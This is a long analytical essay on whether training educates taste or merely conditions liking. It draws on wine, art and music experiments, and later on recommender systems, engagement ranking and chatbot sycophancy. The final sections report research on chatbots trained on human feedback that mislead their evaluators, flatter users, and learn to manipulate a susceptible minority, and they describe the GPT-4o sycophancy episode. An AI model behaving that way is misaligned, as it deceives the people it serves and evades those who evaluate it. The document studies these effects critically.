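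The criticism identifies a real gap. Suppose a video platform spends two years teaching a football fan to find betting exciting, without ever showing him a bookmaker's advertisement. He then starts to gamble heavily. He knows the odds and has read the warnings, so each bet may be an informed decision in the ordinary sense. But the platform changed what he wanted long before he had a bet to decide on. A regulator could argue that the platform's effect on his behaviour was enough, but would have to trace his losses back through two years of videos.

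A ban on distorting preferences would be hard to apply, however, because it requires some idea of what an undistorted preference is. Franklin and colleagues define preferences so broadly that they include any mental process, conscious or not, that makes a person like or dislike something. Nearly every music recommendation could affect a preference in this sense. They narrow the ban by requiring a purpose, and suggest that an AI system aims at an outcome if it had other options, can recognize the outcome, predicts that its action will bring it about and benefits from it. They also consider how covert the influence is, but concede that this is only a rough guide because guilt trips can be manipulative and open. A music service could meet all four conditions for a purpose if it taught its subscribers to love string quartets after predicting that quartet lovers seldom cancel, and the regulator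 would still have to decide whether it had distorted their taste or educated it.

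## Telling expertise from conditioned liking by experiment

A regulator could partly settle by experiment whether a music service had educated its subscribers' taste or distorted it. If the service taught them to perceive more, they should now hear things in a quartet that they used to miss. If it only gave them conditioned liking, which is liking produced by pairing or repetition without any gain in perception, they will enjoy quartets more but hear nothing new in them.

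A listener whose perception has improved ought to be able to do several things besides liking the music more:

- She can tell two similar performances apart without knowing which is which.
- She judges the same recording in much the same way on another day.
- She tends to agree with people who learned from other teachers, since they are all responding to the same music.
- She can use what she has learned on works she has never heard.
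- Irrelevant information, such as the price of the ticket, affects her judgement less.
- She can describe what she hears so that somebody else can find it.

Hume would have expected most of this from a true judge, but people with no taste can also pass some of these tests.

### How pairing makes people like things

One source of conditioned liking is evaluative conditioning, which Schmidt and De Houwer (2012) define as a change in how much people like one thing because it has been paired with another. In their example, an experimenter repeatedly shows people one neutral picture with a smiling face and another with an angry face. People later rate the first picture more highly, although they have learned nothing about either.

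*Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments of this kind. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) cite an earlier experiment in which the effect grew with the number of pairings and levelled off after about 20, and Hofmann and colleagues report something similar. Walther and colleagues also explain that experimenters normally test the picture by itself afterwards. If people still like it without the smiling face, their attitude to the picture has changed. Recorded laughter can raise the rating of a joke without changing people's attitude to the joke itself.

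Conditioned likings can last for days or weeks, so we can't identify an educated taste by its persistence. But a liking that came from a smiling face may fade or reverse if the face later appears with an angry expression, or if people learn something bad about the person. Someone who likes a whisky for its smoky taste has no reason to stop drinking it if they learn something bad about the film star who advertised it.

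The experiments show that liking can rise when there is nothing more to perceive. That is enough to raise doubts about trained taste, although most people's feelings about a neutral picture are weak, and a love of Beethoven may form differently.

### Telling wines apart

Roman Weil asked wine drinkers to pick the odd one out of three glasses, to test whether they could taste a difference that critics consider important. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) summarizes his results. In 2001 the wines differed only in vintage. The critic Robert Parker had rated one excellent or better and the other average or worse. Tasters picked the odd one out 41 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. In 2005 Weil compared a producer's reserve bottling with its regular one from the same year, and 40 per cent of the answers were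 correct. In both experiments, one wine cost about ten times as much as the other.

These figures make the tasters look better than they were, because some of the correct answers were lucky. Suppose that a share d of the tasters can always tell the wines apart and that everyone else guesses. The share c who answer correctly is then:

c = d + (1 − d) / 3

d = (3c − 1) / 2

With 41 per cent correct, d is about 12 per cent. With 40 per cent correct, it is 10 per cent.

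Weil also found that tasters who picked the right glass were about as likely to prefer the bad vintage as the good one. Goldstein and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary drinkers don't share the experts' preferences. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because by the formula above more than 70 per cent of those tasters had guessed. Even if everyone who could taste the difference had preferred the good vintage, only 64 per cent of the successful tasters would have chosen it, since the guessers would have split evenly.

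An experimenter who wants to know what discriminating people like should test each participant several times, because someone who only guesses has about a 2 per cent chance of getting 8 or more right out of 12.

Even a perfect score would show only that a person can detect a difference, not why they like what they detect. Suppose a wine teacher gives a pupil a chocolate every time she correctly identifies the smell of oak. The pupil may become excellent at detecting oak and also come to love it because of the chocolate. Tests with unlabelled glasses would show that her perception had improved, but not that her liking was conditioned, however many she took.

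### Giving the same wine the same score

If expert judges respond to what is in the glass, they should give the same wine similar scores each time they taste it. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports a test of this from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received 30 samples, three of which came from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year.

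Only about 10 per cent of the judges scored identical samples of a wine within a single medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, which suggests that they recognize faults more reliably than they rank good wines.

*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* turned this idea into a test. Judges pass if they give identical wines similar scores, and the test accounts for the possibility of doing so by luck. When the paper applied the test to the results of a major competition, few judges passed, and many who failed had long careers in the wine industry.

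Tasting 30 wines in a row is probably hard on anyone's palate, so the same judges might do better with five wines at home. But competitions award medals based on these long tastings. The results are good evidence that a gold medal depends partly on luck and that years of experience don't guarantee a reliable judge.

Consistency is also worthless by itself. Elsa, whom the cult conditioned to love all jazz, may give every recording 10 out of 10 today and again next week. To count in her favour, her scores would also have to distinguish between recordings. One common measure combines the two requirements:

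reliability = B / (B + W)

B is the variance of a judge's average scores across different works, and W is the variance of their scores when they judge the same work again. If B is 100 and W is 25, reliability is 0.8. Elsa's B is zero, so her reliability can't rise above zero, however steady she is. But a judge who always prefers the sweetest wine might have a reliability close to 1, so we can't use reliability to tell whether a judge notices much.

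### Price labels

Drinkers can't learn anything about a wine's taste from its price that they couldn't learn by tasting it. In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (2008), Hilke Plassmann and colleagues tested whether the price still affects how much people enjoy the wine. Participants tasted wines in a brain scanner, believing that the wines were different and differently priced, though some were the same. They said that a wine tasted more pleasant when its stated price was higher. Activity also rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area that researchers associate with experienced pleasure.

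Marginal Revolution's blog post *Wining about Neuroeconomics* (2008) sums up the finding as a $90 bottle tasting better than a $10 bottle of the same wine, and questions the need for a scanner to discover that. The scans are useful because people might say they prefer the expensive wine to avoid looking ignorant, and brain activity is harder to fake than a stated preference.

An experiment with beer supports the same conclusion without using a scanner. Goldstein and colleagues describe how researchers added vinegar to ordinary beer and told some people before they tasted it and others only afterwards. Both groups knew about the vinegar when they rated the beer, but those told beforehand rated it significantly lower. The information seems to have changed the taste itself as well as people's opinion of it.

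Baba Shiv, one of Plassmann's co-authors, told Stanford University (2008) that price "can actually affect real quality". This is true only if quality means enjoyment. If a wine merchant counts only customers' reactions, a new price label has improved the wine, even though it has made those reactions less reliable evidence of what is in the bottle.

Another co-author, Antonio Rangel, defends the drinkers. In Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception*, he says it makes sense to combine what we taste with other information about how good an experience is. The article adds that people are right to think price and quality go together, which would make price a relevant cue.

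Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people enjoy expensive wine more than cheaper wine when they don't know the price. Robin Goldstein, a food and wine critic, organized 17 tastings in the United States in 2007 and 2008. The 506 volunteers gave 6,175 ratings to 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150. Neither the tasters nor the people serving them knew which wine was which. Tasters rated each wine from 1 (bad) to 4 (great) before discussing it with anyone. About 12 per cent of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

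The researchers estimated how ratings changed with the logarithm of the price, so that a rise from $5 to $50 counts the same as one from $10 to $100:

untrained tasters: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)

trained tasters: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

If one wine cost ten times as much as another, untrained tasters would rate it about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale, and trained tasters about 7 points higher. The two groups differed clearly, but the margin of error for the trained tasters was too wide to show that they preferred expensive wine. Price and training together explained only about 0.5 per cent of the variation in ratings.

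This undermines Rangel's defence for untrained drinkers, because they would be slightly better off treating a high price as a warning. The results are more favourable to trained drinkers, whose preferences agree with market prices even when they can't see the label.

But the market isn't independent of the experts. Goldstein and colleagues cite research showing that Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux. If wine courses teach students to admire the styles that critics like, and merchants charge more for those styles, trained tasters will prefer expensive wine without tasting anything that others miss.

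Training was also associated with less enjoyment of ordinary wine. The two groups' predicted ratings are equal at about $26, and trained tasters gave lower ratings to anything cheaper. For a $10 bottle, the formulas predict a rating of 2.10 from a trained taster and 2.23 from an untrained one. About nine in ten ratings were for wines costing $15 or less, so the trained tasters probably enjoyed most of the wine less than the untrained tasters did.

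A person's ratings can be unaffected by price labels even if they can't perceive differences between the wines. A man with a heavy cold, who can't taste anything, may give every wine a 2 whatever the price on its label. The test is most informative for people who have already shown they can distinguish the wines.

### Familiarity and the Impressionist canon

Familiarity is another cue that could change people's judgement without helping them perceive more. People tend to like things more if they have encountered them before, even when they don't remember it. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. If it explains why people admire famous paintings, their admiration is weaker evidence of quality than they suppose.

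Cutting (2003) investigated this using the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a rich painter who bought works by his friends Monet, Renoir, Degas and others. He left them to the French state, which accepted some and rejected the rest. Cutting paired each of 66 images from the collection with a different image by the same artist, similar in subject, style and date. He and an assistant then searched Cornell University's libraries for reproductions of all 132 images and found 4,232 in 980 books.

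He showed the pairs to 166 students and asked which image they liked better. They chose the more frequently reproduced image 59 per cent of the time, although they said they recognized fewer than 3 per cent of the images. Students who had taken an art history course chose it just as often as those who hadn't. A group of 19 academics and graduate students chose it 57 per cent of the time, and another class of 112 did so 58 per cent of the time. Children aged between 6 and 9, who had seen few Impressionist paintings, chose it only 51 per cent of the time.

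Adults may prefer the more reproduced paintings because publishers reproduce the better ones and adults can see that they are better. The children's choices don't rule this out, because children may lack a trained eye as well as exposure to art. Cutting therefore changed the exposure himself. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed a class a few of the images for about two seconds each, without comment. By the end, he had shown the less reproduced image in each of 51 pairs four times and its partner once. When 116 students then chose from each pair, they preferred the more reproduced image 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the same pairs in the earlier class.

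This is good evidence that brief exposure, weeks earlier, can change which of two paintings people prefer. Cutting compared classes from different years and didn't assign students at random, but the shift was large and appeared in 41 of the 50 pairs that changed at all. He goes too far in concluding that exposure can explain all of his results and that there is no need to suppose that viewers detect quality. He paired works by the same major artist, most of them presumably good, so there may have been little difference in quality to detect. This made the experiment a poor test of whether viewers can detect quality.

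A fairer test would include bad paintings. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) start from the view, held by most philosophers, that works of art have stable values and that people's judgements are sensitive to those values. If so, seeing a painting repeatedly should help people notice its faults as well as its merits. They showed people landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American artist whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics".

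Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) report in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* that people who had seen the Kinkade paintings repeatedly liked them less, which didn't happen with the Millais paintings. Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, makes the stronger claim in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* that people liked the Millais paintings more. That claim isn't needed to show that exposure doesn't always increase liking, because the same treatment affected people's liking for the two artists' paintings differently.

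But quality might not be the cause. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined many studies of repeated exposure, and Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* summarizes the result as a curve in which liking rises, peaks and then falls. Liking for Kinkade's paintings may peak sooner, perhaps because they are brighter or simpler. A catchy song can become irritating in a week even if it is very good. Using more than one artist of each kind would help, since two painters differ in many ways besides quality.

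Meskin and colleagues propose repeated exposure as a rough test of whether a work is bad. While choosing bad paintings for a later experiment, they considered some by Armen Eloyan but dropped them because the paintings grew on them. If researchers include only bad paintings that they themselves like less after repeated viewing, their selection partly determines the result. They would do better to have other people choose the paintings and to fix the list in advance.

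An experiment can distinguish expertise from conditioning better by how liking changes across paintings than by whether it rises overall. Pairing paintings with pleasant pictures should raise the ratings of good and bad ones alike, while learning to see their quality should widen the gap between the two.

### Agreement between people with different teachers

Experts cite agreement more readily than any other marker of expertise, but it can arise in several ways that have nothing to do with expertise. The children Cutting tested agreed strongly with one another, and the preferences of every age group correlated with those of every other at above 0.63, apparently because they all liked bright colours. The adults also agreed among themselves. The first class's preferences correlated at 0.84 with those of the academics and graduate students on the 25 pairs that both groups judged. But the children's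 preferences were not reliably related to the adults'.

Agreement does not prove expertise, because the seven-year-olds agreed and they are not experts. Their agreement shows that they respond to something in the paintings, but not that they notice more than other people. The adults' agreement may reflect the posters and calendars they had seen.

Bourdieu would add that experts agree because they attended the same schools. To rule this out, a researcher needs judges who learned from different people, with different examples, and have never discussed their judgments with each other. Wine critics do badly even on the easier test of whether experts agree at all. One study that Goldstein and colleagues cite found no substantial agreement among expert ratings. The critics may have no special skill, or they may all taste accurately but like different things. To find out which is true, researchers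 could ask them for a score and also ask factual questions about the wine, such as which of two glasses contains more acid.

### New works and useful descriptions

Someone who has memorized what a teacher said about ten paintings may have nothing to say about an eleventh, so tests should use works that are new to everyone in the study. Asking only whether people like these works isn't enough, because conditioned attitudes can spread from individual examples to others of the same kind, as Elsa's love of jazz presumably extends to records the cult never played to her.

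Familiarity can also spread to works people haven't seen. Cutting's first class claimed to recognize 2.7 per cent of all the images but 9.4 per cent of Degas's dancers. Degas made about 600 pictures of dancers, and Cutting suspects that the students had seen similar pictures rather than the ones in the study. A useful test of transfer would ask people to make a difficult distinction in unfamiliar works. Failing outside the tradition they know shouldn't count against them, since a trained musician may hear very little in the music of another country.

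Descriptions test a critic's words as well as their perception. Saying that a wine tastes of blackcurrants is informative only if it helps us pick out the wine. In a third experiment, from 2007, about half of Weil's tasters picked the odd one out. He then asked them to match a critic's description to the right wine, and only about half of the successful tasters did so, about as many as would by guessing.

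By the earlier formula, half of those successful tasters could really tell the wines apart. If the description had helped all of that half, and the others had guessed, 75 per cent would have matched it correctly. Lucky guessers explain the actual result less well than they explain Weil's findings about preference. But the critic may still have described a real quality in words that only trained readers understand. For example, someone who has never smelled cedar can't use the word to identify a wine.

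Putting a perception into words can also damage it. In *A New Problem for Aesthetics*, Melchionne argues that people often don't know what in a work causes their response to it. Part of his evidence is verbal overshadowing, a loss of accuracy when people describe something they have seen. In one experiment, people who described a face in detail after seeing its picture remembered it less accurately. The jam studies found a similar problem when students analysed their reasons for liking something. A good listener might therefore fail to describe a solo, or remember it less accurately after trying. Experimenters should ask for descriptions after all the other tests.

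### A test with three groups

None of the studies of trained people can show that training caused the difference. Goldstein and colleagues ask whether trained tasters acquired their taste, or whether people born with a certain kind of palate are more likely to take wine courses. To find out, researchers would have to assign the training at random and test everyone before and after it.

Suppose a researcher recruits 300 adults who seldom listen to jazz and assigns 100 to each of three groups. The experiment runs as follows:

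1. Everyone takes a set of tests.
2. The taught group attends 20 sessions over four weeks. A presenter plays the same ten recordings of solos each time. She points out where a soloist leaves the tune and comes back to it, and then asks the listeners to find such places themselves.
3. The conditioned group hears the same ten recordings equally often. The same presenter sits in front of them and smiles, while a screen shows beaches and parties. She says nothing about the music. After 20 sessions, each recording has had about as many pairings as conditioning seems to need.
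4. The untouched group hears no jazz.
5. A week later, and again after three months, everyone takes the tests with new solos.

Musicians record all the test solos for the experiment, using the same instruments. In each of 12 trials, listeners hear three solos on one tune and pick the odd one out. Either two of the solos return to the tune at the end and the third never does, or one returns and the other two never do. The recordings show which answer is correct, just as the key in Hume's story showed that there was iron in the wine.

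Listeners then rate 30 solos from 0 to 10, and several solos come up three times without warning. For some of the other solos, the researcher tells half of each group that a famous player made the recording and the other half that a student did. (Everyone learns the truth at the end.) Next, each listener describes a solo in writing, and people who took no part in the sessions use the description to choose between two recordings. Finally, the listeners watch an acted scene in which the presenter is cruel to a waiter, then rate the music again.

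If teaching improves perception and conditioning doesn't, the results should look roughly like this. The numbers are guesses about an experiment that nobody has run:

| Test | Taught | Conditioned | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, correct answers out of 12 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Rating of the ten session recordings | Rises by 2 points | Rises by 2 points | No change |
| Ratings of new solos | Some rise, others fall | Nearly all rise a little | No change |
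| Reliability over repeated hearings | Improves | No change | No change |
| Effect of the "famous player" label | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Strangers who match the description correctly | 70 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Ratings after the scene with the waiter | Nearly unchanged | Fall | Unchanged |

A listener who guesses will get 4 out of 12 right on average, and the average for 100 guessers will nearly always fall between 3.7 and 4.3. An average of 7 in the taught group would therefore be clear evidence of learning.

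The rise in liking for the session recordings is the same in the first two groups, so a music service that counted only plays couldn't tell them apart. The results in the other rows could conflict. If the taught group scored 7 but still gave an extra 1.5 points to a famous player, its members would have learned to hear more in the music without relying much on what they heard when they judged it. If the conditioned group scored well above 4, repeated listening would have trained their ears without a teacher. A fourth group, which heard the recordings with no presenter or pictures, would show how much of the conditioned group's new liking came from repetition alone.

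The researcher would still need to check whether the taught group had been conditioned to like what they detected, as happened to the pupil with the chocolates. One way is to teach everyone in the group to hear whether a soloist returns to the tune, but have the presenter show half of them her approval of solos that return and the other half her approval of solos that wander off. If liking follows from perception alone, both halves should prefer the same new solos. If each half prefers the kind that the presenter praised, her praise has determined which kind they like, even though they can all hear the difference.

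## What systems trained on human reactions do to their judges

Nobody has run the three-group jazz experiment, but researchers have studied how recommender systems and chatbots affect the people whose reactions engineers use to train them. Most find that people's verdicts shift, but that doesn't by itself mean their taste has changed.

Suppose Finley gives a new jazz record four stars and would have given it three a year ago. There are several possible explanations for the extra star:

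- The app displayed a prediction of 4.5 stars and Finley's answer drifted towards it. Finley likes the record no more than before, and would have given it three stars without the number.
- Finley believes something new about the record, perhaps that a famous player made it. The extra star will disappear if Finley learns that this is false.
- Finley's taste has changed. Months later, Finley also rates other new jazz records more highly, with no prediction on the screen and no mistaken beliefs about who is playing.

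The app's score rises by one star in each case. We can call these a change of rating, a change of belief and a change of taste. Only a change of taste raises the question of whether the app has cultivated Finley's taste or manipulated it.

### Predicted ratings that pull the real ones

Some websites show people a prediction of how much they will like something and later ask how much they liked it. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the prediction acts as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it. An earlier version in the *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings* gives the details.

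In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a sitcom they had never seen. The researchers gave most of them a made-up prediction, supposedly from a recommender system, that they would rate the episode either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. Among people who saw the prediction before the episode, those told 4.5 rated it 3.48 on average and those told 1.5 rated it 2.78. A group that saw no prediction rated it 3.22.

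Other participants saw the number only after the episode, just before they rated it. Their averages were 3.43 and 2.88, and the timing made no significant difference, although it did in the experiment with vinegar in beer. A number shown after the episode can't have changed what it was like to watch, so Adomavicius and colleagues think the anchor works while people are choosing their rating. With about 30 people in each group, they could have missed a modest effect of timing, but most of the shift seems to be in the ratings rather than in the experience of watching.

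The number influenced participants less when the researchers described the system as still in early development. The gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer significant. Some people may have reasoned that a reliable system knew their taste and that they must have enjoyed the episode more than they thought, which would be a change of belief.

The second experiment used a real recommender system, which had learned from each person's ratings of other programmes. When the researchers secretly raised or lowered its predictions by 1.5 points, the two groups' ratings differed by 0.52 points, after adjusting for the system's original predictions. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and each extra point in the displayed prediction raised their rating by about 0.35 points.

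Anchoring also makes a recommender system look more accurate than it is. Let r be the rating that someone would give without seeing a prediction, p the prediction and y the rating they actually give. If the anchor pulls every rating 35 per cent of the way towards the prediction, then:

y = r + 0.35(p − r)

|y − p| = 0.65 × |r − p|

Suppose the system shows a listener a predicted rating of 5 for a joke she would otherwise rate 3. She rates it 3.7, so the company measures an error of 1.3 points instead of 2, even though the system has learned nothing about her. The company may then use the 3.7 to train the next version.

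*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), by the same researchers, reviews later work on anchoring. In one set of experiments, people said how much they would pay for songs they could actually buy. Raising the displayed rating by one star raised that price by almost 20 per cent, even though the buyers had to listen to a sample first. Because the effect appeared in prices, it evidently wasn't just careless use of the star scale, although buyers may have trusted the system to know how much they would enjoy the song later. None of seven ways of displaying the predicted rating removed the bias. But lists of recommended items without ratings had no detectable effect on what people said they liked, which suggests that the number causes most of the bias.

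The researchers call the effect preference pollution. The name is a little misleading, because they have shown only that people's stated preferences shift. They acknowledge that little research had examined whether the effect lasts for a day, a week or a month.

### Counting clicks or asking people

Social media platforms mostly rank posts by engagement, which includes clicks, replies and time spent on a post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this gives people what they say they want.

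In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and, for each one, said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Twitter's experiments had found that its ranking kept people on the site longer than a chronological list. But Milli and colleagues found that participants didn't prefer the political tweets the ranking selected. The ranking also favoured emotional tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and participants felt worse about that side after reading them. Participants reported feeling happier when reading the ranked tweets, as the researchers had expected, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, which the researchers had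 expected to decrease.

Economists have usually trusted behaviour more than surveys, since people may say they want the tweets they think they ought to want. That could explain part of the result, but a general dislike of algorithms is unlikely to, because participants judged the tweets in a mixed order.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar conflict between what people value and what their feeds promote. They asked 715 American users of X about their values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but X's ranking tended to promote values that went against theirs (average correlation −0.15). A second study found the same conflict for Democrats but a slight match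 for Republicans.

Replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they sometimes replied to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, yet X is known to give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An angry reply could therefore lead X to show the user more posts that anger them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers recorded only 961 reactions from 149 people and say it still needs a causal test.

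A woman who replies to a post because she despises it raises the ranking system's score without coming to like anything new. She is a little like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, since she acts on an impulse she would rather not have. Neither study shows that a feed changed anyone's taste. Milli and colleagues' finding about people's feelings towards the other political side comes closest, but they measured those feelings immediately after each tweet, so it is safest to treat the effect as a passing reaction, like a change of rating.

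Asking people what they want has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues built a timeline from the tweets each participant said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility but possibly more posts that agreed with the participant's politics. A music service that played only what subscribers asked for might never have played Finley any jazz.

### Calling a system manipulative without giving it a mind

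If a feed did change people's taste, we would still need to decide whether it had manipulated them. Definitions that require an intention, such as Noggle's, are hard to apply to software. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, therefore examine four features that a definition for AI might use:

- Incentive: influencing people in this way increases the system's reward during training.
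- Intent: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

They use "intent" in this sense mainly to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident. They say the term implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status, and that its designers remain responsible for it.

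One example is a video platform that steers people into a long series. After four episodes, viewers may keep watching so that the time already spent doesn't feel wasted, even if they no longer enjoy it. The platform has an incentive to do this if it measures success by hours watched. Engineers could test for intent by changing the system's environment so that long series no longer increased viewing, retraining it, and checking whether it stopped recommending them. The influence is covert if viewers don't realize why the platform suggested the series. Whether it is harmful depends partly on how they would otherwise have spent the time.

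An incentive to manipulate people doesn't guarantee that a system will do so, because it may never learn to act on that incentive. A system with random settings could also conceivably manipulate someone by chance. But if we ignore intent, we have to count harmful behaviour as manipulation even when a system tried it only once while exploring its options.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They classify an influence that people know about as persuasion if people accept it and as coercion if they don't. This is too simple, since it would make a teenager's open nagging coercion.

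Harm is the hardest feature to apply to taste. One way to measure it is to estimate how a person's preferences would have developed without the system and compare that with what happened. But researchers must decide whether "without the system" means random videos, the newest videos, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all. They must also judge whether the difference was bad. Finley might have spent those weeks getting into opera instead of jazz, and it's not obvious that opera would have been better.

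Some researchers avoid this judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what pupils believe, and would be useless if it didn't. A pupil can also consent to such a program, as can someone who asks a music service to help them appreciate string quartets.

The four features show who would have to supply the evidence, though they don't provide an agreed definition. Engineers can investigate incentives and intent, and users can say what they knew. But outsiders seldom have enough access to investigate incentives and intent themselves, and the companies that do may not want to publish the result. When Carroll and colleagues were writing, Twitter had published some of its ranking code but not its model weights, which auditors would have needed most.

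### Chatbots that flatter

Companies often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a chatbot's answers, and engineers build a model that predicts those ratings and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model rates highly. Carroll and colleagues warned that this rewards a chatbot for winning approval by any available means. They mention the hypothesis that chatbots sound authoritative even when wrong because this tone misleads the people who rate them.

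In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human feedback misleads the people who evaluate it. They gave people three to ten minutes to check the model's answers to reading questions or programming problems. The training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. The training changed what people believed about the answers, which the researchers could detect because these tasks, unlike judging jokes, have right answers.

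In the same year, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots directly on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate that 2 per cent while treating the others normally. The experiment involved no real judges, so it can't show that anyone's rating, belief or taste changed. But it suggests that a company could test a chatbot on typical users and fail to notice that it manipulates a few others.

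OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. This behaviour is called sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Trials with a small number of users had looked positive, although some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly off. The episode is good evidence that approval can reward flattery in a widely used product, but we can't tell from it how the flattery affected the people who received it.

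Controlled experiments published later in 2025 give better evidence. Myra Cheng and colleagues had people read or hold conversations about personal conflicts, some from their own lives. Those given sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Steve Rathje and colleagues had people discuss political topics with chatbots and found that sycophantic ones made their views more extreme and more certain. Participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and enjoyed them more than chatbots that disagreed with their views.

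These are changes in what users believe about a quarrel or a political question, and about their own judgement. Participants thought the flattering chatbot was unbiased, which is especially troubling because people are unlikely to guard against an influence they mistake for fairness. But the experiments were short and didn't test taste. If a chatbot praises every poem a woman writes, she may overestimate her poems, but we don't know whether she would also come to prefer bad poems by other people.

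### Pictures and poems by unknown makers

Studies of AI art and writing come closer to measuring taste because they ask people what they like. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI, and guessed whether a human or an AI had made each one. Afterwards, participants could name their favourite.

People judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.6 per cent when other participants judged the same pictures. After allowing for differences between people and between pictures, Chen and colleagues estimated that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The association was about equally strong for AI-made and human-made pictures, and no weaker among people who had never seen any of the pictures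 before.

The participants who most disliked AI art chose an AI-made favourite 47 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who liked it most. Of the people who disliked it and chose an AI-made picture, 80 per cent thought a human had made it. They weren't necessarily being inconsistent, since someone can dislike most AI pictures and love an exceptional one.

The test can't show whether people liked a picture because they thought it was human-made or thought it was human-made because they liked it. It also can't show how good AI art is in general, because the participants were mostly readers of one blog, and its author had left out AI pictures with obvious defects.

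Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who had written them. Five were by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson, and five were by ChatGPT. On average, participants rated the AI poems higher. For each extra point they gave a poem's quality on a seven-point scale, the chance that they thought a human had written it was 11.5 points higher. Many readers therefore seem to have preferred the AI poems and taken them for human work.

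The researchers told one of two other groups that famous poets had written all the poems, and told the other that an AI had. The first group rated the poems higher. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that beliefs about authorship change how people rate a poem. But the label gave a famous name as well as a human author, so some of the effect may come from the poets' fame.

It is less clear that people who react to such a label are making a mistake. A wine's price adds nothing to its taste, but some people value a poem partly as one person's attempt to tell them something. If they like it less after learning that nobody was trying to tell them anything, they may be applying a standard they already had. But snobs might give the same reason, and an experiment on labels can't distinguish them from people who already held that standard.

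Expert readers can also come to prefer AI writing without their taste changing. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked expert and ordinary readers to compare short passages in the styles of well-known authors, without saying which were by people. The experts strongly preferred the human passages when the AI had worked only from instructions and examples. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts tended to prefer the AI passages. Most likely, the writing had improved by the standards the experts already held.

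### Whether anyone's taste has changed

There is strong evidence that systems can change ratings, good evidence that they can change beliefs, and very little direct evidence that AI output changes what people later like. None of the experiments described here on anchoring, flattery or authorship followed people for months and then tested them on new works. The studies of Twitter and X measured what the ranking promoted rather than how users' preferences developed.

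A lasting change is still quite possible. Cutting's brief showings of Impressionist paintings seem to have altered his students' preferences weeks later, and a platform that chooses much of someone's music for years has far more opportunity to change their taste. But Cutting's students saw the paintings in a lecture hall, and exposure may work differently when people can skip a song they dislike or notice that their recommendations have become repetitive.

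*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that users could limit how far recommendations shift their opinions by clicking less once they notice a shift. The model assumes that people return toward their innate opinions when they stop clicking. That assumption is false if a platform can change someone's taste permanently, and only a study of real people could show whether it can.

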